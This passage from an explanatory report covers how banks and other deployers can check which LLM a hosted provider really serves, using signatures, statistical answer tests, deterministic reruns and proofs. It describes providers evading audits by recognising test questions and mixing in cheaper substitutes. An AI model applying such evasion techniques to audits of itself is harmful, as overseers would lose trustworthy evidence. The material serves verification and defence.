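The *model transparency* project's signing software runs both checks in that order. The signature is needed to detect an attacker who replaces the files and the list together, and the hashes are needed to detect altered files that arrive with a genuine list. Because the signature covers the whole list, the checks also detect a swapped tokenizer when the weights are genuine.

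The recipient still has to know whose key made the signature. Publishers can sign with a company's existing certificates, a bare key, or Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to the signer's login, valid only long enough to sign one model, and records the signature in a public log. If a rogue employee signed a model in the company's name, the company could find the signature in that log.

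Adoption is still patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has also integrated the standard. As of May 2026, the latest release of the signing library, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

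### Bills of materials

A signature identifies a model's files but doesn't show where they came from. An AI bill of materials records their origin by listing what went into the model. In ralphbean's GitHub proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the list covers the model's components, its training datasets, the foundation models it builds on, and its software dependencies. It could show the bank that a specialist "mortgage model" is a modified version of a general model the bank has already rejected.

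The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both began as inventories for ordinary software and later added fields for AI models, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. In an internet draft, which is one person's proposal and not a standard, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic means of verifying it. A publisher can sign the inventory, as ralphbean suggests, but the signature proves only who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature would still be valid if the publisher had left out a dataset.

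Maruseac and colleagues plan to let a model's signature cover some of the same information, including the model's version, training data sources and the hardware used.

### The file and the server

Suppose the bank's provider downloads a signed model, runs both checks and sends the bank the results. The bank can be confident that the provider has the right file, but the provider could still use a quantized copy to answer the bank's requests. That copy would fail the check, because rounding the weights changes the hash, but the bank can't make the provider check the copy it uses. The bank receives only unsigned text. According to Sharif, no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. Some chips can report which software and model they loaded, which a later section covers.

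If the bank runs the model itself, the gap mostly closes, because the bank checks the signature, loads those exact files, and controls the system prompt, filters and settings. It still has to specify the version carefully. Red Hat's guide to vLLM shows that an operator can do this with a commit id, which is fixed, or a branch name, which can later point to different files. If the operator leaves the setting blank, the software uses the default version. The tokenizer and the model's code have separate version settings.

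Self-hosting is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive at low volumes. DeepSeek's V4 Flash fills 166.9 gigabytes, so it needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and realistically four to leave room for the documents it processes. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, running four around the clock costs about $5,800 a month. The bank in the previous section would pay DeepSeek only about $80 a month to process its 10,000 monthly applications on the hosted V4.1 Flash. At OpenAI's listed prices, even GPT-6 Astra would cost the bank $3,000 a month, or half that if it can wait for batch processing.

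The bank could cut the bill to about $480 by running the chips for two hours a night, since most mortgage applications can wait until morning. But it would need engineers to maintain and secure the system, and they would probably cost more than the chips. It can self-host only a model whose developer releases the weights, so a bank that has approved GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable doesn't have this option.

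When a bank hosts the model itself, it knows what it loaded, but a regulator or a rejected applicant still has to rely on the bank's records, much as the bank would have relied on a provider's. The bank can also keep the files, so if someone disputes a decision five years later, it can rerun the application with the same weights and settings. A provider would have shut down a hosted snapshot of that age long before then.

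## Testing a model from outside by its answers

A bank that can't run its model itself can still send questions to the hosted one and study the answers. If it also has a reference model, a copy it knows to be authentic, it can ask both the same questions and compare. But LLMs answer with some randomness, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Different models also often give the same answer. A single answer therefore proves very little, and the bank has to compare batches of answers.

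### The hypothesis test

Fix a set of questions. Let *P* be the spread of answers that the reference model gives to them, and *Q* the spread that the served model gives. The bank has to choose between two hypotheses:

*H*₀: *P* = *Q*

*H*₁: *P* ≠ *Q*

The bank starts by assuming *H*₀, and rejects it only if the answers it collected would be very unlikely under that assumption. The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting *H*₀ when it is true. The bank sets this rate in advance, usually at 5 percent. The power is the probability of rejecting *H*₀ when it is false, and it depends on how different the two models are and how many answers the bank collects. Judging a test requires both numbers, because a test that never raised an alarm would have a false alarm rate of zero but also zero power.

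Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form. To measure the gap between *P* and *Q* they used an existing statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel *k*, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are. Let *y* and *y′* be two answers from the reference model, *z* and *z′* two answers from the served model, and E the average over many draws. Then

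MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar one model's answers are to the other's. If the models are the same, comparing answers across them is equivalent to comparing answers within either one, so the terms cancel to zero.

Suppose the bank asks only whether a pay slip supports the income on the application, and the answer must be "yes" or "no". The kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference model outputs "yes" 70 percent of the time, and a substitute outputs it 60 percent of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two substitute answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A reference answer and a substitute answer match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The squared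 discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02.

If the provider sends only a fifth of the calls to the substitute, the bank sees "yes" 68 percent of the time, and the squared discrepancy falls to 0.0008. The squared discrepancy is proportional to the square of the substituted share, so it is a twenty-fifth of what it would be under full substitution. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the bank would need about 350 answers from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting full substitution, and about 8,400 from each for the same chance of detecting the mixture.

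The bank can only estimate the true percentages from its samples, and two samples from the same model will also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, it can shuffle all the answers, split them at random into two groups, compute the discrepancy between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the discrepancy between the original samples is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the bank rejects *H*₀.

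Exact matching doesn't work for longer answers, because two fifty-word answers are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character. This kernel can't detect every possible difference, but it needs far fewer samples.

### The audit of Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They gave each model 25 passages from Wikipedia to continue and collected about ten continuations of each. The test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was better at telling different models apart, with 100 percent power for most pairs. The exceptions were closely related models, such as the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, for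 which the power was 75 percent.

In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the reference model themselves. They treated both full precision and 16-bit precision as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. He discloses this in the paper.)

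These are established companies that a bank might well buy from, unlike the anonymous resellers of shadow APIs. But the test shows only that the answers differ, not why. A flagged endpoint might run a quantized copy or apply one of the customer's settings incorrectly. By the MMD measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the sample answers suggest a less serious problem. Perplexity's answers varied less than they should have, and a wrong setting could have caused that.

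The discrepancy is also a poor guide to quality. Across pairs of endpoints, it explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. A bank that gets an alarm knows that its model's answers have shifted, but it would have to rerun its own mortgage tests to find out whether the shift matters.

### Names, classifiers and log probabilities

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the available checks work when a provider serves a quantized copy or mixes two models.

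The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked each of several models such questions 500 times. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A system prompt that told a model it was Llama generally made it claim to be Llama. A model can also misidentify itself without such an instruction. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of new conversations.

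A second approach is to train a classifier, a smaller AI system that learns to recognise each model's style. In earlier research, classifiers told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each original model and 10,000 from an 8-bit copy of it, the classifiers picked the right one between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

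LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool used in the audit of shadow APIs, takes the same general approach. It distinguishes 42 model versions by their answers to eight questions, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Cai and colleagues also ran the MMD test on two Llama models with 70 billion weights, replacing some of the answers with ones from an 8-bit copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5 percent. That was also the false alarm rate, so the test would flag a provider that mixed in the copy no more often than an honest one. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from the copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher power of 77.4 percent, but that was a median over several kinds of alteration, including watermarks.

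Cai and colleagues found their strongest evidence without special hardware in the log probabilities, the model's scores for each word it writes. These carry much more information than the text, and identical weights should produce identical scores. But the scores shifted slightly when the researchers changed the serving software or the type of NVIDIA chip. Across 100 questions, even with randomness turned off, none of the commercial services they tried ever exactly reproduced the text of a local copy. A verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a lightly quantized model might fall within it. Many banks couldn't run this check anyway, because it requires a copy of the weights and access to the log probabilities. As of March 2025, Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities, and OpenAI's returned them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

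A difference this hard to detect often has little effect on average accuracy. The 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84 percent on a broad knowledge test, against 78.17 for the original. But on a mathematics test, the 8-bit version of the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 15.2 percent, against 20.4 for the original. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare errors, such as misreading the accounts of self-employed applicants, and those may be what a lender most needs to know about.

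### Comparing ranks

The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer to each question from the served model. It works like this:

1. The verifier sends a question once to the served model and 100 times to its own copy of the reference model.
2. It scores every answer by how unexpected the words are to the reference model. For each word, it looks up how far down the reference model's list of likely next words that word comes, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer.
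3. It finds where the served answer ranks among the 100 reference answers.
4. It repeats this for 100 questions and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If *s*ᵢ is the score of the served answer to question *i*, and *m* is the number of reference answers, the rank is

*r*ᵢ = (number of reference scores below *s*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ × number equal to *s*ᵢ) / *m*

where *U*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the two models are the same, the served answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch up, the models differ.

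Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power at every level of substitution, from none to all, and took the average. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Against a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, they averaged 0.59 and 0.50. Both tests were weak against 8-bit copies, the mildest form of quantization, and the rank test was little better than the MMD test there. No average exceeded 0.16 on everyday questions or 0.26 on mathematical ones.

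The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from Mistral 7B, and because the MMD test compares texts position by position, it flagged the service every time. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service 21 percent of the time. The rank test flagged it only 19 percent of the time with the space still missing.

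The rank test requires the weights, so a bank that uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable can't run it.

### Differences that honest providers introduce

Honest providers may serve the same model with different system prompts, default settings and software, each of which can shift the answers. If an honest provider's system prompt lowers the share of "yes" answers to the pay slip question from 70 to 65 percent, the squared discrepancy is 0.005. That is about six times the discrepancy from a dishonest provider that sent a fifth of the calls to another model. If the bank sets its threshold high enough to accept the honest provider, it will also accept the dishonest one.

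Hidden prompts seem to be common. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the input token counts that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the counts they should have reported. For 44 percent of the endpoints, the counts didn't fit the model's official format, in some cases because the provider had added its own prompt.

AgentProv, the method that Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose, is meant to be less sensitive to such prompts. It is for models that use tools, such as a planning assistant that can search files or send messages. The verifier gives the model a task and several tools that could each do it, such as three different calendars, and records which one the model chooses. The verifier repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, which takes 1,000 calls and costs less than a dollar. The kernel is exact matching, as in the pay slip example, so the discrepancy is computed from the squared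 differences between how often the two models chose each tool.

AgentProv, the MMD test and the rank test each told apart all 630 possible pairs of 36 models, so AgentProv's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The researchers tested this by adding three harmless system prompts, the shortest a single space, to each of five models. The prompts didn't change the weights, so every alarm was false.

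Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *KBF*, which uses questions about obscure facts. A question is useful if the reference model gives the same answer every time, even a wrong one, because another model is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Their experiment also covered five models, each under six combinations of system prompt, settings and added documents.

| Method | False alarms in the AgentProv experiment | False alarms in the KBF experiment |
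|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 10 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Rank-based test | 8 of 15 | not tested |
| LLMmap | 3 of 15 (adapted version) | 19 of 30 |
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 | not tested |
| KBF | not tested | 0 of 30 |

One of the six combinations in the KBF experiment told the model to act as a finance compliance assistant, which is close to what a bank would do, and the MMD test raised a false alarm for all five models. Each team's method did best in its own experiment, so a third-party comparison of all the methods would be useful. Still, the two teams agree that the MMD test flags honest providers far too often when the prompts differ.

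Whether these are false alarms depends on what the bank wants to know. If it only wants to know which weights are running, the test should ignore system prompts. But a hidden prompt can also change who gets a mortgage, and a bank would want an alarm for that. AgentProv probably wouldn't raise one. A bank that validated the whole served configuration may be better off with a more sensitive test, even if that means more alarms to investigate.

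In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the company TokenRhythm Technologies build honest variation into the null hypothesis. They use a pool of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of one reference, and set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent for each one. Under this stricter requirement, the MMD test and the rank test had no power to detect 10 percent substitution in 200 requests.

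Their own method assumes that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while occasional substitution leaves a few answers that look wrong under any settings. It first finds the level of randomness that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely under the reference model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. In 13 of 16 cases, the method detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With long answers, the method almost never detected it, even at 25 percent substitution. This is a problem for deployers, because a provider that is slow to update or quietly goes back a version would be serving that previous release.

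### Testing with the provider's help

The tests get much stronger if the provider cooperates. In the auditor-assisted method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, a trusted auditor draws up a different secret list for each model before it goes into service, covering about 30 percent of the model's vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour the listed words. The add-on is active only when the model writes a summary of its reasoning, which some services display next to the answer. Later, the auditor counts the listed words in a summary and checks whether the count is normal for the named model.

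With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the test detected an average of 97.5 to 100 percent of substitutions, depending on the subject. The main experiments used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, much smaller than a bank would be likely to choose. When the researchers rewrote the summaries, average detection fell to 79 percent. In the worst case, 63 percent of forged summaries passed as genuine.

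The larger limitation is that the method checks only the summary, not the answer. A provider that generates the two separately can use the right model for the summary and another for the loan recommendation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proving which model produced the answer would require something more, such as hardware attestation.

### Conversations that change hands

All of these methods assume that a model has its own recognisable way of answering. In November 2026, Tian showed that this isn't quite true in long conversations, because a model that takes over a conversation from another starts to write like its predecessor.

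Tian had one model answer the first four turns of a conversation, then had a cheaper model continue it. A classifier detected DeepSeek's model in 97 percent of cases when that model wrote the whole conversation, but in only 72 percent when it took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper relative of Sonnet, detection fell from 87 to 54 percent. Detection seems to fall because the second model imitates the first one's style. When Tian had a third model paraphrase the earlier turns, much of the effect disappeared, and when the earlier turns were rewritten in a third model's style, the second model drifted towards that style instead.

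A reseller has a financial reason to switch models partway through a conversation. Customers' programs resend the whole conversation with every request, so later turns cost the most. Switching after the fourth of eight turns saved 52 to 61 percent of the bill. The risk is small for a bank that sends each loan application as a single request, but greater for the staff officer, since planning a brigade's move could easily take dozens of exchanges.

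Long conversations also cause false alarms. Tian asked models to pick random numbers, which is another way to fingerprint them, and compared their answers in long conversations with their answers in new ones. With the new conversations as the reference, the genuine Claude Sonnet failed in 28 percent of long sessions and the genuine Gemma 3 27B failed in all of them. The MMD test rejected the genuine version of all nine models that Tian tried. Tian got better results with a smaller version of Fang and colleagues' obscure-facts test, which flagged 3 percent of sessions where the model had not been swapped and 97 percent of sessions where it had. This gives their method some independent support.

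Tian addresses this by giving the reference model the same conversation history. At each turn, the verifier sends the conversation so far to the developer's official API four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones. After four turns, this detected 81 percent of substitutions, with a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent, and cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The official replies have to be collected at about the same time as the reseller's. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test wrongly rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions.

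### Where the reference comes from

Tian's remedy and Fang and colleagues' questions about obscure facts both work on closed models because the developer's API serves as the reference, which makes them good tests of resellers. Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints at six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude. On one platform, answers from "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the official version's on 47.9 percent of the questions, while repeated answers from the official version differed on 4.3 percent. Auditing GPT-6 Astra this way costs about $0.67, not counting the cost of creating the questions.

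A bank that buys directly from the developer can compare the model's answers only with earlier answers from the same company. As a second use of their test, Gao and colleagues suggest collecting a batch of answers on the day the model is approved and comparing later batches with it. This can show that the model has changed since approval, but not that it was the named model to begin with.

This testing detects accidents better when they affect a larger share of requests. Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests for most of the month. For a customer with that average share, the squared discrepancy would have been about 1/15,600 of what it would be if every request had been misrouted, and no affordable test would have detected the fault. At the 16 percent peak, it would have been about 1/39. But the faulty routing was sticky, so a bank might have had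 most of its requests misrouted and could then have noticed within a day of testing.

### A provider that recognises the test

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only check works reliably against a determined provider. A provider that can tell test questions from ordinary ones can use the right model for the tests and a cheaper one for everything else. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) had already raised this problem for image classifiers in *PublicCheck*, so they designed their test images to look like normal ones.

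Many tests of language models are easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple classifier on several common kinds of test question, and it identified 98 percent of the test questions while mistaking 1 percent of real requests for tests.

The people who design the newer tests think they can stay ahead of providers that try to recognise test questions. Zhu and colleagues take their questions from real conversations. Fang and colleagues can reuse questions between audits or generate new ones in private. Tian's classifier recognised no questions of that kind until it had seen an example, after which it recognised 40 percent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and replacing them often. A bank has an even better source in its own past loan applications, because they are real examples of its normal traffic. None of these methods is guaranteed to work. Zhu and colleagues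 say they haven't tested theirs against a provider that knows how it works, and Fang and colleagues offer no guarantee against one that recognises every question.

Mixing, in which the provider sends only some requests to a substitute model, is harder to counter than recognizing test requests, because it works even if the provider doesn't know which requests are tests. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, AgentProv raised an alarm if the real model handled 40 percent of the requests, but not if it handled half. Fang and colleagues did better by sending every batch of questions twice. They reached a 95 percent detection rate when a much cheaper model handled 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the pair of models.

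The two sides disagree partly because they have different providers in mind. A provider that has made a mistake isn't trying to hide it, so a test that costs a dollar is well worth running every week. If a provider wants to cheat, the tests limit how much it can substitute and raise its chance of getting caught. That should deter a large cloud company much more than an anonymous reseller, who has little to lose. A pass is therefore decent evidence if the bank already had some reason to trust the provider, but weak evidence otherwise.

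### False accusations

A bank that tests an honest provider every week at a 5 percent false alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year. If it suspends the model each time, applicants wait, staff go back to reading pay slips by hand, and the bank pays to validate a replacement it didn't need. A command that drops its planning tool in the middle of an operation could be worse off. The provider may lose customers over something it didn't do. It can't easily prove it was honest, because if a harmless system prompt caused the alarm, more answers from the same endpoint will keep failing the same test. For these reasons, Fang and colleagues treat the false alarm rate as the most important measure of safety.

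A larger share of accusations will be wrong where cheating is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 endpoints at reputable companies, or 2 percent, serve the wrong model, and a verifier tests all of them with a power of 77 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The verifier will flag about 15 of the 20 bad endpoints and 49 of the 980 good ones, so roughly three out of four accusations will be wrong. The 2 percent rate is hypothetical, but the real rate is probably low for the kind of provider that a bank or a defence ministry uses.

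Wang, Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to treat an alarm as a sign of different behaviour, not as proof of misconduct. Before accusing anyone, a bank could repeat the test with new questions and a stricter threshold. If two independent tests each have a 1 percent false alarm rate, both will flag an honest provider once in 10,000 tries, but repetition doesn't help if a hidden prompt is the cause. The bank could also check the number of input tokens on its bill against its own count, since a mismatch may reveal such a prompt. It could then ask the provider what changed. If the provider says nothing changed, the bank needs evidence from inside the service, either from someone repeating the computation or from hardware that reports what it loaded.

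## Repeating or proving the computation

The tests in the previous section measure how a model usually behaves, so the bank can't use them to determine which model processed a particular application. To find out, a verifier with a copy of the weights can run the model on the application again and compare the result with the answer the bank received. Alternatively, the provider can attach a mathematical proof that specific weights produced the answer, and the bank can check the proof without having the weights.

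### Why identical models give different numbers

Repeating a run exactly is hard because chips round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but an LLM does billions of additions for every word, so small differences can add up.

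The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is, because the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab, a company, identifies this as the main reason hosted models don't repeat their outputs exactly (quoted in Willison, 2025). The type of chip and the software version matter too. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones they use (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

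The differences are tiny, and the model usually picks the same token. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with randomness turned off. A verifier that required identical text would often accuse honest providers.

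### Repeating a run within a tolerance

The verifier can avoid most of this trouble by feeding the provider's finished answer into its own copy of the model and checking, at each position, whether the provider's token was a plausible choice. One odd token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the provider's text. This is also often three to five times faster than generating a new answer, since the model can read all the tokens at once.

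*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider keep a record of the model's largest activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 2,000-token loan recommendation would need about 16 kilobytes. In its own experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. However, later work by Karvonen and colleagues says its single threshold fails on small changes such as quantization, and *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC misses some edits to the prompt and to the model's early layers.

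Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, needs no record beyond the answer itself and the seed. An LLM gives every possible next token a score, adds some random noise to each score, and writes the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so anyone with the same seed can recreate it. The check works like this:

1. The bank and the provider agree on the weights, the precision, the sampling settings and the way a seed becomes noise. The verifier runs this configuration on machines it trusts and measures how much honest runs differ.
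2. The bank sends an application with a seed of its own choosing, and the provider answers as usual.
3. The verifier feeds the application and the answer into its copy of the model and gets the scores for every position in one pass.
4. At each position, it adds the noise and finds the token it would have written.
5. It measures how far the provider's token fell short of that one.
6. It averages the shortfalls over the whole answer, or over several answers, and raises an alarm if the average is above what honest runs produce.

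Write *ℓ*ᵢ for the score of token *i*, *g*ᵢ for its noise and *T* for the temperature, which controls how much the noise counts. The total is

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

If the provider wrote token *t* and the verifier would have written token *v*, the shortfall is

*δ* = *z*ᵥ − *z*ₜ

The shortfall is zero when the provider's token is the one with the verifier's highest total. Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.21 for "stable" and 14.20 for "steady", and the provider described the applicant's income as "steady". The shortfall is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If the provider instead wrote "irregular", with a total of 9.70, the shortfall would be 4.51, which is almost certainly too large to come from rounding. The method caps very large shortfalls so that one unusual token doesn't dominate the average.

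Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. 300 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, considering only false alarm rates up to 1 percent. A milder change, rounding the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits without changing its weights, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

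So one 2,000-token recommendation would normally be enough to expose a 4-bit copy, but the bank might have to pool several to detect the milder change. If the model answers only "approve" or "decline", a single answer contains almost no evidence.

### Deciding what counts as honest

The verifier sets the tolerance by running the agreed model on every setup it considers acceptable and measuring how far the results spread, so the tolerance depends on which setups it accepts. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the 30-billion-weight Qwen model with Hugging Face's software, the same weights gave results that deviated about as much as they did with the 8-bit memory. The researchers left these runs out of their honest set. Including them would have meant tolerating the 8-bit memory as well.

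Even without those runs, the honest set for this model covered two generations of NVIDIA chips. That variation hid a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 until the researchers gave more weight to rare, large shortfalls. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, it detected every change the researchers tried within a few thousand tokens. A bank that plans to use this method should therefore specify the chip type and serving software in its contract, along with the model's name.

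The researchers also tested Activation-DiFR, a version that keeps a compressed record of the model's activations. It detects a 4-bit copy from two tokens and, with matching hardware, needs less than half a byte per token. However, a provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the text through the real one to produce a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would save nothing, because it would still have to run the real model on the full text. But by their own figures, processing an existing text is often several times faster than generating it, so some saving could remain. Token-DiFR doesn't have this weakness, because once the bank has fixed the seed, very few texts would pass the check.

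Few providers both let customers set a seed and publish how they use it. With other providers, a customer can still test an open model by turning randomness off, since the provider should then always return the highest-scoring token. This works well for catching honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could use the real model only for those requests.

### Runs that match exactly

The tolerance would be unnecessary if the provider's software always did its arithmetic in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software in 2025, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it produced identical output in 1,000 runs of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on the same idea.

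In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well those modes work. They checked whether the model's next-token scores matched bit for bit when they changed the batch, how the software split the prompt, and what it kept in memory. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test.

One of these tests matters especially for repeat runs, because the provider generates an answer one token at a time but the verifier reads it all at once. In one of its two configurations, SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same scores both ways in only 3 of 384 comparisons on Llama. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because the designers of these modes mainly wanted to cancel the effect of the batch. But a verifier that expected identical scores from a deterministic mode would have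 wrongly accused an honest provider in the other 381 comparisons.

Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, that produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. They also proved, under some assumptions about the compiler and the connections between components, that its scheduling and memory management can't change the result. The guarantee applies to one fixed model, software setup and type of hardware, so the verifier needs the same chips as the provider. Matching results also don't show that the answer is what the model's designers intended, because a faulty program can repeat the same error.

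Exact repetition slows a server down, although estimates of how much vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's output by 56 percent, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower software too. It proposes checking and correcting only the requests that need it. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable software for both training and serving, with "minimal performance overhead". If DeepSeek's experience is typical, lost speed will soon stop being a good reason for a provider to refuse exact repetition.

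*EigenAI* (2026) describes a dispute procedure based on exact repetition. Anyone can challenge an answer within a fixed period, and a committee then reruns the request and votes on whether the new output matches the original byte for byte. An operator that loses the dispute can forfeit money it has deposited.

### How many answers to check

A bank doesn't have to repeat every run. Suppose the provider uses a substitute for 5 percent of answers and each check is decisive, meaning that it always detects a substitute and never accuses an honest answer. A randomly chosen answer comes from the right model with probability 0.95, so the chance that *n* checks find at least one substitute is

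1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For 59 checks this comes to 95.15 percent, and for 58 it is just under 95. More generally, if the provider cheats on a share *α* of answers and each check detects a substitute with probability *d*, the number of checks needed for 95 percent confidence is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *αd*)

*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this formula to show that very weak checks can work. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its answers and each check detects 1 percent of substitutes, an auditor needs about 3,000 checks. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks would also be enough for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

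The number of answers that must be checked rises quickly as cheating becomes rarer. If each check is decisive, detecting cheating takes 299 checks when it affects 1 percent of answers and 2,995 when it affects 0.1 percent. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which affected 0.8 percent of requests, would have taken 373. Running that many checks is practical, whereas no practical behavioural test would have detected a fault that rare. Anthropic could have run these checks, but outsiders couldn't, because they don't have Claude's weights.

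False alarms are a serious problem if the bank treats one failed check as proof. If each check has a 1 percent false alarm rate, an honest provider has a 45 percent chance of failing at least one of 59 checks. The bank can instead pool the evidence from all 59 answers, as Token-DiFR does, or require exact repetition, which an honest provider should never fail.

The bank must also wait until it has received the answers before choosing which ones to check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a flaw in an earlier scheme. The verifier requested evidence only after the answer had gone out, so the provider could serve customers from a cheaper model and run the real one only to answer the verifier. To prevent this, the provider must commit to its record before it learns which answers the verifier will pick. With Token-DiFR, the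 answer is the record, so a bank that logs its answers and seeds already has this protection.

Random checks help an individual applicant much less. If the provider swapped the model for only one of the bank's 10,000 monthly applications, the bank would have to check 9,500 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it. An applicant who disputes a refusal needs that one answer checked. The bank can do this if it has kept the prompt, seed and settings, and if someone still has the weights.

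### Proving which weights produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for the verifier to hold the weights. The provider starts by publishing a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. Like a hash, it ties the provider to those exact numbers, because finding other weights that fit the same code is practically impossible. The rest goes roughly as follows:

1. The bank sends an application. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and keeps the intermediate numbers.
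2. The provider makes a commitment to the intermediate numbers too, so it can't change them later.
3. It hashes what it has committed to so far, and uses the result as a source of random numbers. It can't choose these numbers, and it learns them only when it is too late to adjust anything.
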